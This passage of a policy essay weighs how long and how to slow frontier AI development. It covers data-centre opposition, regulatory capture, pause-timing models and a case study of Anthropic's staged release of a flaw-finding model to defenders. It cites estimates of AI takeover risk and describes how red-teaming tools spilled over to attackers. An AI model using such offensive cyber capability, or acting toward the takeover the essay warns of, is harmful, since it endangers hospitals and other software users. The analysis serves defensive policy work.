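The voters worried about water, electricity, noise and land, and their reasons had little to do with dangerous AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises energy bills and pollution. In Texas, opponents also objected to a tax exemption that could cost the state $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). One organiser said people connected this money with the closure of their schools.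 Amodei sees the hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI.

This opposition succeeds where campaigns about catastrophic risk have struggled because it reverses Olson's problem. The burdens of a data centre fall on one town, whose residents know one another and can vote on it, while its benefits go mostly to people elsewhere.

It could also slow AI by accident. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion of American data centres. At the AI Futures model's growth rate of 180 per cent a year, 100 units of computing power would become 280 after a year. If that expansion fell by 45 per cent, the total would be 199. By the square-root rule used earlier, research at the end of that year would be about 16 per cent slower than with the full expansion.

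The real effect would probably be smaller. Newton notes that companies can build in other states or countries, and a moratorium on construction doesn't affect existing chips. A company short of chips can also take them from its customers to keep its capabilities research at full speed. Hospitals and security teams would then lose computing power without the hazard being delayed. A compute cap would instead delay the hazard and leave them their computing power.

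AI companies can also easily buy off this kind of opposition. If they paid for their own electricity and water, many residents might drop their objections, and the models would be just as dangerous. The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning a local data centre fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards for AI safety and worker protection. This suggests that some opponents care about more than noise. But campaigners who want to slow AI for safety reasons can't rely on an alliance with people who want cheaper electricity.

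### Whether companies want rules to protect themselves

Critics suspect that AI companies ask for regulation to keep out competitors, a form of regulatory capture. Compliance costs that a trillion-dollar company can absorb might ruin a start-up. A company that is ahead can also gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order. Suppose one company has four times its rival's computing power and, by the square-root rule, does research twice as fast. If both may use only 15 per cent of their computing power for capabilities, the leader is still twice as fast, and the rival has less chance of overtaking it by taking risks.

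AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* instead accuses the companies of never having been sincere. They said throughout 2023 that they favoured regulation, but their enthusiasm faded when the political mood changed. If the accusation is right, the bigger danger is that companies will ask for rules only while none are likely to pass, rather than that they will get the rules they ask for.

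Anthropic defends its proposals by saying they would bind Anthropic itself. It supported state laws that apply to it, and its suggested rules exempt developers with modest revenue and research budgets, which protects most start-ups. Willison reports that Anthropic also denies ever having called for a ban on models with openly available weights. It does want a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and also protect Anthropic's sales, so its safety and commercial motives are impossible to separate.

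The political spending also gives this defence some support. If strict rules clearly benefited the largest companies, OpenAI's president would have little reason to help fund Leading the Future, which campaigns for lighter ones. But its other donors invest in many smaller companies, which would suffer more from compliance costs.

A rule's effects matter more than the motives of the company backing it. The dairy industry's self-interest is a reason to examine a margarine ban closely, but it isn't evidence of whether margarine is harmful. A legislator can ask whether the rule would cost its backers as much as their rivals, whether anyone independent writes and runs the tests, and whether a new company could afford to comply. Exempting small developers partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, but as training costs fall, an exempt company may become able to build a hazardous model.

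### When restriction becomes acceptable, and for how long

Visible harm can make a restriction acceptable quickly if the law is already drafted. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the American drug industry in 1959, but his bill had stalled by the summer of 1962. In July, newspapers reported how narrowly the United States had avoided approving thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress passed a much stronger version of the bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October. Since then, drug companies have had to prove that new medicines work.

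Public shock can also fade before a bill passes. Four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a proposal to extend background checks for gun buyers failed in the Senate, although polls showed large majorities in favour. The opponents were well organised and cared more about the issue than most supporters did. The polls on AI could be equally misleading.

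Opportunities to regulate technology have often passed without a law. Newton gives the example of social media, which Congress has not meaningfully regulated despite the alarm that followed the 2016 election. Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI after just under 15 months. Political support can also shift within a day. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how, in July 2025, supporters of a proposal to stop states from regulating AI had just reached a deal in the Senate when one of its authors withdrew and the proposal collapsed.

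At METR's reported doubling time, models' time horizons would grow about 18-fold in fifteen months, so a law that took that long to write would apply to systems very different from those that existed when drafting began. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends a strategy it calls "radical optionality", which resembles Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes. Governments would quickly create the necessary institutions, sources of information and legal powers but avoid heavy regulation for now. This suits the present politics well, because it goes little further than the employees' statement.

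Opponents would also resist a restriction less if they lost less from it. A compute cap that leaves companies more chips for serving customers would give them some revenue in return. Rules that apply to every frontier developer would remove the fear that a rival will gain, and visible Chinese cooperation would weaken Trump's main objection. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism. Without it, companies would fear that an administration might use a blocking power to punish its critics.

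Legislators could put money for defences in the same bill as the restriction. The laboratories and security companies that stood to receive it would then have a reason to lobby for the whole bill, giving the restriction some of the organised support it lacks. But Congress might keep the popular spending and drop the restriction in the final negotiations. To prevent this, the bill could release the money only once the testing agency had started work, though that would delay the defences if the agency was late.

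## How long a slowdown should last and what to do with the time

A slowdown should continue only while each further year reduces the expected harm from AI by more than the expected harm of waiting. The harm of waiting includes the deaths that advanced AI would have prevented and the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends civilisation in the meantime.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, which Carlsmith uses as the background risk for individuals. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely. Another year of delay is then worthwhile for civilisation as a whole if it cuts AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, and for people now alive if it cuts it by more than 0.75 points. Carlsmith puts the required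 cut at 0.1 to 1 point and thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. McAleese's guess of one point a year would be enough in both cases, but only narrowly for people now alive.

These thresholds are too high when AI is very dangerous. If AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, people who die during the delay lose only a 50% chance of being saved, so both thresholds fall by half. They also fall if superintelligence would leave some of the other dangers in place, which Carlsmith thinks is likely in its first years.

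### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning only to people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence would lower death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never building it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

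Bostrom notes that this figure could also be the share of people who die. Judged by average life expectancy, it would then be worth killing 96 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. That measure is therefore a poor guide on its own, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

He then asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the AI risk today and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the present death rate and *m*₁ the death rate if superintelligence goes well. The best delay is

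*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high. His own figure is better for a delay of a few years, because it is the share of people who actually die each year. It is too low for a delay of several decades, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The table shows the best delay under each assumption. The last column is for civilisation as a whole, using Carlsmith's 0.1 per cent and assuming that success would end all other existential risk.

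| AI risk today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | People now alive, 2.5% death rate | People now alive, 0.75% death rate | Civilisation, 0.1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 26 years | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
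| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |

The weight given to future generations affects the best delay most when safety research is slow. If research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best delay at Bostrom's death rate is zero, because too few people now alive would live to benefit from waiting. For civilisation, the best delay is 170 years, far longer than any agreement is likely to last. But if research halves the remaining risk each year, the best delay is between four and eight years in all three columns, so people who disagree about how much future generations matter could still agree on a slowdown of several years.

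The same formula gives the level of AI risk at which waiting should end. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, this level is 19 per cent with Bostrom's death rate, 6 per cent with Carlsmith's, and 0.9 per cent for civilisation. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

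Carlsmith therefore objects to advocates who want a formal proof of safety, or near-complete consensus, before development resumes. Once the risk is down to 1 per cent, further research can lower it by at most one percentage point, while the other dangers continue. He still concludes that an ideally coordinated world would slow down for at least a few years and possibly much longer.

In Bostrom's later calculations, valuing distant years of life less lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better life after success usually shortens it. Giving priority to the worst off also shortens it, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says his results do not support any particular policy by themselves, and many of them favour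 a short pause once the dangerous system exists.

### What to do with the time

In September, Amodei wrote that developers "must make wise use of the time we gain". This matters under the stopping rule because a year of slowdown in which nobody makes AI safer or builds defences brings only harm. The main uses of the time are doing safety research on real models, putting defences in place, and creating institutions that can approve the next step.

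How much time safety research needs depends on who does it. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith expects they would need a very long slowdown if the problem is hard. He would rather have AI systems do most of the work. The slowdown's rules would then have to leave researchers enough computing power and models capable enough to help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would instead use the time to make humans more intelligent. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, so a slowdown of a year or two would be of little use.

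If a slowdown is meant to let a defence arrive before the hazard, its length depends on how far the defence is behind. In the earlier illustration, the defence is 36 months away and the hazard is 24 months away, so a 12-month halt closes the gap if defence work continues at full speed. If defence work runs a third slower during the halt, the halt has to last 18 months. If defence work stops too, the gap stays at 12 months however long the halt lasts.

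A defence may also provide little protection until it is finished. A government that judged each year of delay separately might give up after the first because it had gained so little. It should compare the losses from the whole remaining delay with the protection the finished defence would provide, and stop waiting if the expected completion date keeps moving later.

Someone also has to be able to decide that development may continue. Evaluators need to know how fast AI is improving, how much of the research AI does, and how companies divide their computing power. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends that outside groups start measuring all three now, to lay the technical foundations for a pause. The same measurements would help officials decide when to end one, because without them a slowdown could make models safer without anyone being able to show it.

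### A single pause or repeated checks

A single pause is easier to verify. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that the biggest data centres were idle. But the pause would end on the agreed date, whether the safety work had finished early or failed.

Carlsmith prefers requiring developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, so that nobody has to assume a single burst of research has solved the problem permanently. Regulators could also change the standard if unapproved projects were catching up, because holding back the careful developers would then gain less time.

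Bostrom's model of safety testing shows the advantage of using test results to decide when to launch an AI system. He assumes that nobody knows how dangerous a new system is, and that researchers test it each time their work has cut its risk by a fifth. A system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time. The system is launched early if the results are good, while bad results mean researchers do more work first.

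Such tests are much better at finding terrible systems than at certifying good ones. Suppose evaluators think a system is equally likely to carry a 20 or an 80 per cent risk. If it passes three tests in a row, they can be over 98 per cent confident that the risk is 20 per cent. If the choice is instead between 10 and 20 per cent, three passes make them only 59 per cent confident that the risk is 10 per cent. Regulators therefore need other evidence too, such as an understanding of why the model behaves as it does.

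Repeated checks could also turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who always wants one more minute before entering cold water. He worries most about a single international body with wide discretion over when to proceed, because no competitor could force it to decide. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter that the field would struggle to recover from.

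Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She considers stopping too little far more dangerous than stopping too much. Carlsmith's figures support her view when the concern is civilisation. Ten unnecessary years would add about one percentage point of existential risk, while launching a system with a 20 per cent risk would add up to 20. The same ten years would harm people now alive much more, because at least 7 per cent of them would die in the meantime. Letting companies keep selling their existing models would reduce wolajacy's problem, because investors would still earn something.

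Participants should write the conditions for resuming before the slowdown starts, while nobody knows whom those conditions will favour. The conditions should specify the necessary test results and level of security, who decides, and when they will review the decision. They should also cover what happens if the slowdown fails, for example how far a rival outside the agreement may advance before the others resume.

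### How a slowdown can go wrong

A slowdown can build up an overhang of unused computing power and ideas. Karnofsky (2023) warns in *We're not ready* about a temporary ban on large training runs that doesn't restrict work on better algorithms and new hardware. After such a ban ended, AI could advance much faster than it would have without the ban, and in a more intense international race.

If such a ban lasted a year, companies would have 2.8 times as much computing power at the end as at the start, assuming the growth rate in the AI Futures model. Better algorithms would also let each chip do the work of 2.8 chips, assuming the rate of progress Carlsmith cites. A company could then train a model with about eight times the effective computing power available a year earlier. The real figure would probably be lower, because algorithms improve more slowly when researchers can't test them in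 large models.

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* objects that a sudden jump requires governments to remove every limit at once, which nobody proposes. This is a fair defence of the proposals, but an election or the collapse of a treaty could end all the limits at once. If governments kept control, they could let training runs double in size every three months, which would spread an eightfold jump over nine months.

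The table gives a measurable sign for each of the main ways a slowdown can fail.

| Problem | Cause | Measurable sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Chips and algorithms improve while training limits stay fixed | The largest training run a company could start today is many times larger than any so far | Limit research as well as training, and raise limits in steps |
| Defence work stalls | Defenders need stronger models than the rules allow | The estimated time until a defence is in use falls by less than one month each month | Give vetted defenders access to stronger models |
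| Background dangers rise | Existing models spread, or other technologies become more dangerous | The same panel of forecasters raises its yearly risk estimate, or serious attacks become more frequent | Recalculate the best delay and restrict the specific danger |
| No agreed standard for resuming | Participants agreed to stop without agreeing on what would be safe | Independent evaluators disagree about resuming when they see the same evidence | Practise the decision on existing models and rewrite unclear criteria |

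A rise in background risk can shorten the best delay. If AI risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best delay is 29 years when the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, but only about eight years when it is 1 per cent. Carlsmith thinks biological risk could plausibly rise in this way as AI makes dangerous skills more common, though he still expects the first few years of safety research to be worth the delay.

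### Slowing now or close to the danger

The case for delaying a slowdown is that safety research becomes more informative as the danger approaches. McAleese points out that researchers will then be more confident they are studying the right kind of system. Bostrom expects very fast progress for weeks or months once researchers can test the dangerous system itself, then fairly fast progress for about a year, then slower gains. He calls his approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios, it is worth even speeding up development to reach this period sooner, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

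The AI Futures Project wants a pause now. From METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own contribution makes progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace the best human research teams in 2027. They consider a pause urgent because companies are not on track to align such a system.

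Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in a November interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers went at full speed.

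Christiano's main reason for acting early is that companies may be unable to slow down later. Their security is weak, so if they built a very powerful system and delayed using it, a thief with no reason to wait could steal the system or the methods behind it. He wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the condition as having both security and alignment ready. Requiring alignment as well would make the pause much longer, since nobody knows how to tell when alignment is ready.

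Gan's model also supports an early pause, but it assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage. Bostrom assumes that this research speeds up greatly once the dangerous system exists, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

Slowing late also requires people to know when the danger is near. Suppose their forecast of its arrival has a standard deviation of six months. If they stop three months before the expected date, there is a 31 per cent chance that the danger arrives first. To reduce this to 5 per cent, they would have to stop about ten months before the expected date. Anyone who takes Christiano's estimate seriously would therefore have little time left, even if they agreed with Bostrom that late research is best.

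The forecasts remain disputed. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50 per cent. One objection in the debate is that if AI stopped now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. Bostrom similarly worries that people will find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one when it would help more. But OpenAI's Pachocki already doubts that any lab can responsibly continue at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

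In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. An early pause to improve security would meet that requirement, because companies can protect their models and secrets without first building a stronger system. They could resume development once independent teams had repeatedly tried and failed to steal a model. They would then proceed more slowly, with checks at each level, and wait longest at the stage when researchers can study the dangerous system directly. If the danger turned out to be further away, the early pause would have taken only months, and the better security would still make a later slowdown easier to maintain.

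## A worked decision: software flaws found by AI

In 2026, AI companies tried to slow attackers' use of AI to find and exploit software flaws, while helping defenders find and fix those flaws first. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public, which delayed attackers' access to it, and gave selected defenders early access so they could start fixing flaws sooner.

Anyone making this decision first has to define what counts as arrival. A flaw in a hospital's software stops being dangerous only after four steps: someone finds it, someone confirms it is real, the software's maintainers write a fix (a "patch"), and the hospital installs it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it. The arrival gap therefore varies by flaw and by user, and a tool that finds flaws faster shortens only the first of the defenders' four steps.

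### How staged access works

Under staged access, a developer gives a few trusted users access to a new model, then widens the group. Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was worried the model would make large-scale AI attacks more likely that year. Participants use the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so they have no copy of it to pass on.

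| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model or benefit from it |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software |
| June | Further partners |
| Early October | Vetted defenders, in three tiers of access |
| 8 October | Any open-source project that asks Anthropic for a free scan |

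*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) describes the June expansion, and *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) covers the October tiers. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*.

OpenAI had introduced a related scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. It lets people who verify their identity and defensive purpose use OpenAI's models for security work with fewer refusals. Unlike Glasswing, which restricted access to the model itself, this scheme restricts only a particular use.

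The early access was valuable because Mythos Preview was much better at this work than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview. Some of the difference may come from a longer or more thorough search.

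Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It planned a general release once it had them. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Pausing release costs a company less than halting research, because it can still sell access to vetted customers.

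### How long the head start lasted

The head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model, whoever built it. There is no agreed date for this, partly because a model can match Mythos Preview on easy flaws but not on hard ones. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated. Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source, reported at about the same time that independent researchers had reproduced Mythos-class discovery with public models. The head start may have been close to zero for ordinary flaws.

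The head start was probably longer for difficult flaws. In May, Anthropic expected that many companies would "soon" have models as capable as Mythos Preview. British officials began to see more AI-assisted attacks in September. If the head start ended then, it lasted about five months. But those attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, which doesn't require a model as strong as Mythos Preview, so the rise in attacks doesn't show that they had one.

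Holding Mythos Preview back could not extend the head start much past a rival's release of a comparable model without good safeguards, so the delay was only as useful as the repairs people completed in the meantime.

### What defenders found and fixed

Defenders found more flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue for 2026 by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI. But Zero Day Clock points out that part of the increase is because more organisations are now allowed to issue catalogue entries.

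Large organisations also fixed more flaws. Microsoft's July release contained a record 622 fixes, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, patched over 1,000 flaws in its core in a month.

It is unclear how much of this came from Glasswing. Its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, but they don't publish every repair to their own products. Outsiders can follow only the flaws that Anthropic's models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The figures below come from Anthropic's running count (Anthropic, 2026) and, for May, also from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

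| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Critics cite a lower number of repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4 per cent, while Anthropic's own figures give 12 per cent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of protection, since a patch works even if nobody replied to Anthropic.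 But on either count, maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws reported to them.

### Why repair was the bottleneck

The delays began before the reports reached maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Anthropic says it and the firms lack the capacity to report every confirmed flaw, although others may already have reported some of the remainder. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

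Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic's models found about 640 possible flaws a week. Maintainers received about 150 reports a week and released about 23 patches. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reports outstanding in November, even if no more arrived. To finish in six months, they would have to work more than seven times as fast.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Glasswing because many of the reports were recent, Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release quietly, and some reports were wrong. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. However, discarding false reports takes maintainers' time,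 which slows the repair of real flaws.

Companies that repair their own software have been much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. That is about 30 times the rate for the open-source reports, though the flaws may have been easier to fix. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

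AI can evidently help to write patches quickly, but open-source projects are short of people who know the program well enough to check a patch and have the authority to release it. Many of these people are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A model that was even better at finding flaws would mainly have added to their backlog.

Money alone doesn't remove the bottleneck in large organisations either. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found. They also describe a week in November when outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, possibly because of hurried patches. A hospital that installs every fix on the day it is released risks breaking its own systems.

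So the people who could repair their own code used the time well, but volunteer projects mostly could not. At 23 patches a week, keeping Mythos Preview private for another month would have allowed about 100 more open-source fixes. Doubling that rate from May to November would have added about 530.

### What attackers did meanwhile

Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the flaws in the catalogue, a share that VulnCheck says has been stable. If that share applied to the whole catalogue in both years, the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled along with the number of flaws in the catalogue, from about 670 to 1,400. This is only a rough indication, because the rules for issuing entries have changed.

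Google's researchers use a narrower count. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100 per cent. Both counts suggest that exploitation is rising, but they don't show how much of the rise AI caused.

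Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has linked AI to attacks more directly, reporting on 24 November "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

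Open models therefore cut the head start short for ordinary attacks, since keeping one model private cannot stop people who use another. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues had predicted in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026) that limits on access would stop working once capable models were widely available. They expected AI to make attacks on obscure, poorly maintained software profitable, because an attacker can try thousands of targets cheaply and needs only a few successes.

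The NCSC's findings also suggest that Glasswing protected against a different problem from the one that grew in the autumn. An organisation has to find and correct a forgotten password or an unprotected internet connection itself, because neither Microsoft nor a volunteer can patch it. Early access to Mythos Preview could do little for a small company that had not switched on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

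Holding back the strongest models can still be useful, even though it did not prevent the autumn's attacks. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If attackers get models this capable, good basic practice may no longer stop nearly all attacks. A release pause can gain time against that danger.

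### Whether the search for flaws helped attackers

Anthropic says Mythos Preview is good at security work because it is good at programming. If so, other models will gain the same skill as AI improves, whether or not anyone trains a model specifically for defence.

The evidence of spillover from defenders' tools is clearer. According to the NCSC, the tools behind the autumn's attacks came from software for "red teaming", in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Zhuo and colleagues want developers to confine such systems to audited test environments and use what they learn to train models that only defend. Confining them would have made the tools harder to misuse, but small organisations that test their own security would also have lost access.

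The flaws Anthropic found have given attackers little help so far. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogue entries to the company and knew of attacks on only two. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4 per cent, there would be about six. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 20, and attackers have had less time to exploit the newest flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July a VulnCheck researcher still thought AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

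Publishing a flaw can help attackers even when the search that found it did not. Google found that the rise in exploitation came mainly from known flaws that already had patches. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes an example from medical software. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws on 8 November and set up decoy systems in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day, and VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 over 23 days. A clinic that installed updates once a month could have been exposed for weeks.

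### What a decision-maker should have done differently

Holding the model back was reasonable, but Anthropic balanced its funding badly, offering 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source security organisations. Volunteers can use credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but credits don't give them more free time.

A rough calculation suggests that funders could have afforded the repairs. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. If each outstanding report needed two weeks of an engineer's full attention, clearing the November backlog would take about 170 years of work. At $200,000 per engineer per year, that would cost $34 million, a third of the value of the credits. The true cost could be lower, because the two weeks are elapsed time, not hours worked. But new engineers would need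 time to learn each program and earn its maintainers' trust, so Anthropic and other funders should have started hiring before the model was ready.

Anthropic should also have matched the number of reports to each project's capacity. It could have sent fewer reports, each with a tested patch, starting with the software whose failure would do the most damage. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) similarly advises organisations that install patches to consider whether attackers are using a flaw and how exposed their own systems are, as well as its severity score. Because attackers use so few of the flaws, setting good priorities could save far more time than patching everything faster.

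Governments should have spent more on basic security for organisations outside the programme. Limiting which systems can be reached from the internet, requiring multi-factor authentication and keeping good logs would have reduced the harm from the autumn's attacks. These measures also work against flaws that nobody has found yet. Hospitals and small firms often lack the staff to do this work, so a grant or shared security team would probably have helped them more than access to a frontier model.

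The length of the release pause should depend on defenders' progress as well as on Anthropic's filters. Better filters would make Anthropic's model safer to release, but they would not repair any software before a rival released a similar model. Anthropic could set a second condition for ending the pause, such as users having installed patches for 80 per cent of the confirmed serious flaws in the most important programs. If a rival was about to release a comparable model, Anthropic could end the pause early and give the remaining defenders access.

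Software researchers have usually published a flaw 90 days after finding it, even if there is no patch. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day deadline for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the flaw themselves. But it would give maintainers who already can't keep up less time to respond, so Anthropic should also help them write and test patches.

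### What evidence is missing

Nobody outside Glasswing can yet say how much safer it made people. Anthropic's count stops when maintainers release a patch, but a patch protects users only after they install it. Partners could publish how many serious flaws they fixed and how long customers took to install the updates, without giving details that would help an attacker.

It would also help to know how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If attackers' models could find 1,000 flaws in a program and defenders fix 1,000 of their own, attackers have nothing left if the two lists are identical, but still have 900 if only a tenth overlap. VulnCheck warned that others will find a flaw first if Anthropic waits too long, and counted about 1,650 duplicates among Anthropic's findings. That count doesn't measure the overlap with attackers, because a duplicate can also be a flaw that Anthropic's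 own models found twice.

Records of attacks are incomplete too. None of the flaws in the medical software appears in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, although VulnCheck saw attackers using eight of them. Investigators would need to record which flaw an attacker used, whether a patch existed and, if they can tell, which AI model was involved. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a release pause kept a dangerous model from attackers or whether the attackers didn't need it.

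Anthropic could test whether repair help gets more flaws fixed. Open-source projects already apply to its free scanning service. If more projects applied than Anthropic could support, it could choose at random which ones also got a paid engineer, then compare how many serious flaws each group had fixed after three months.
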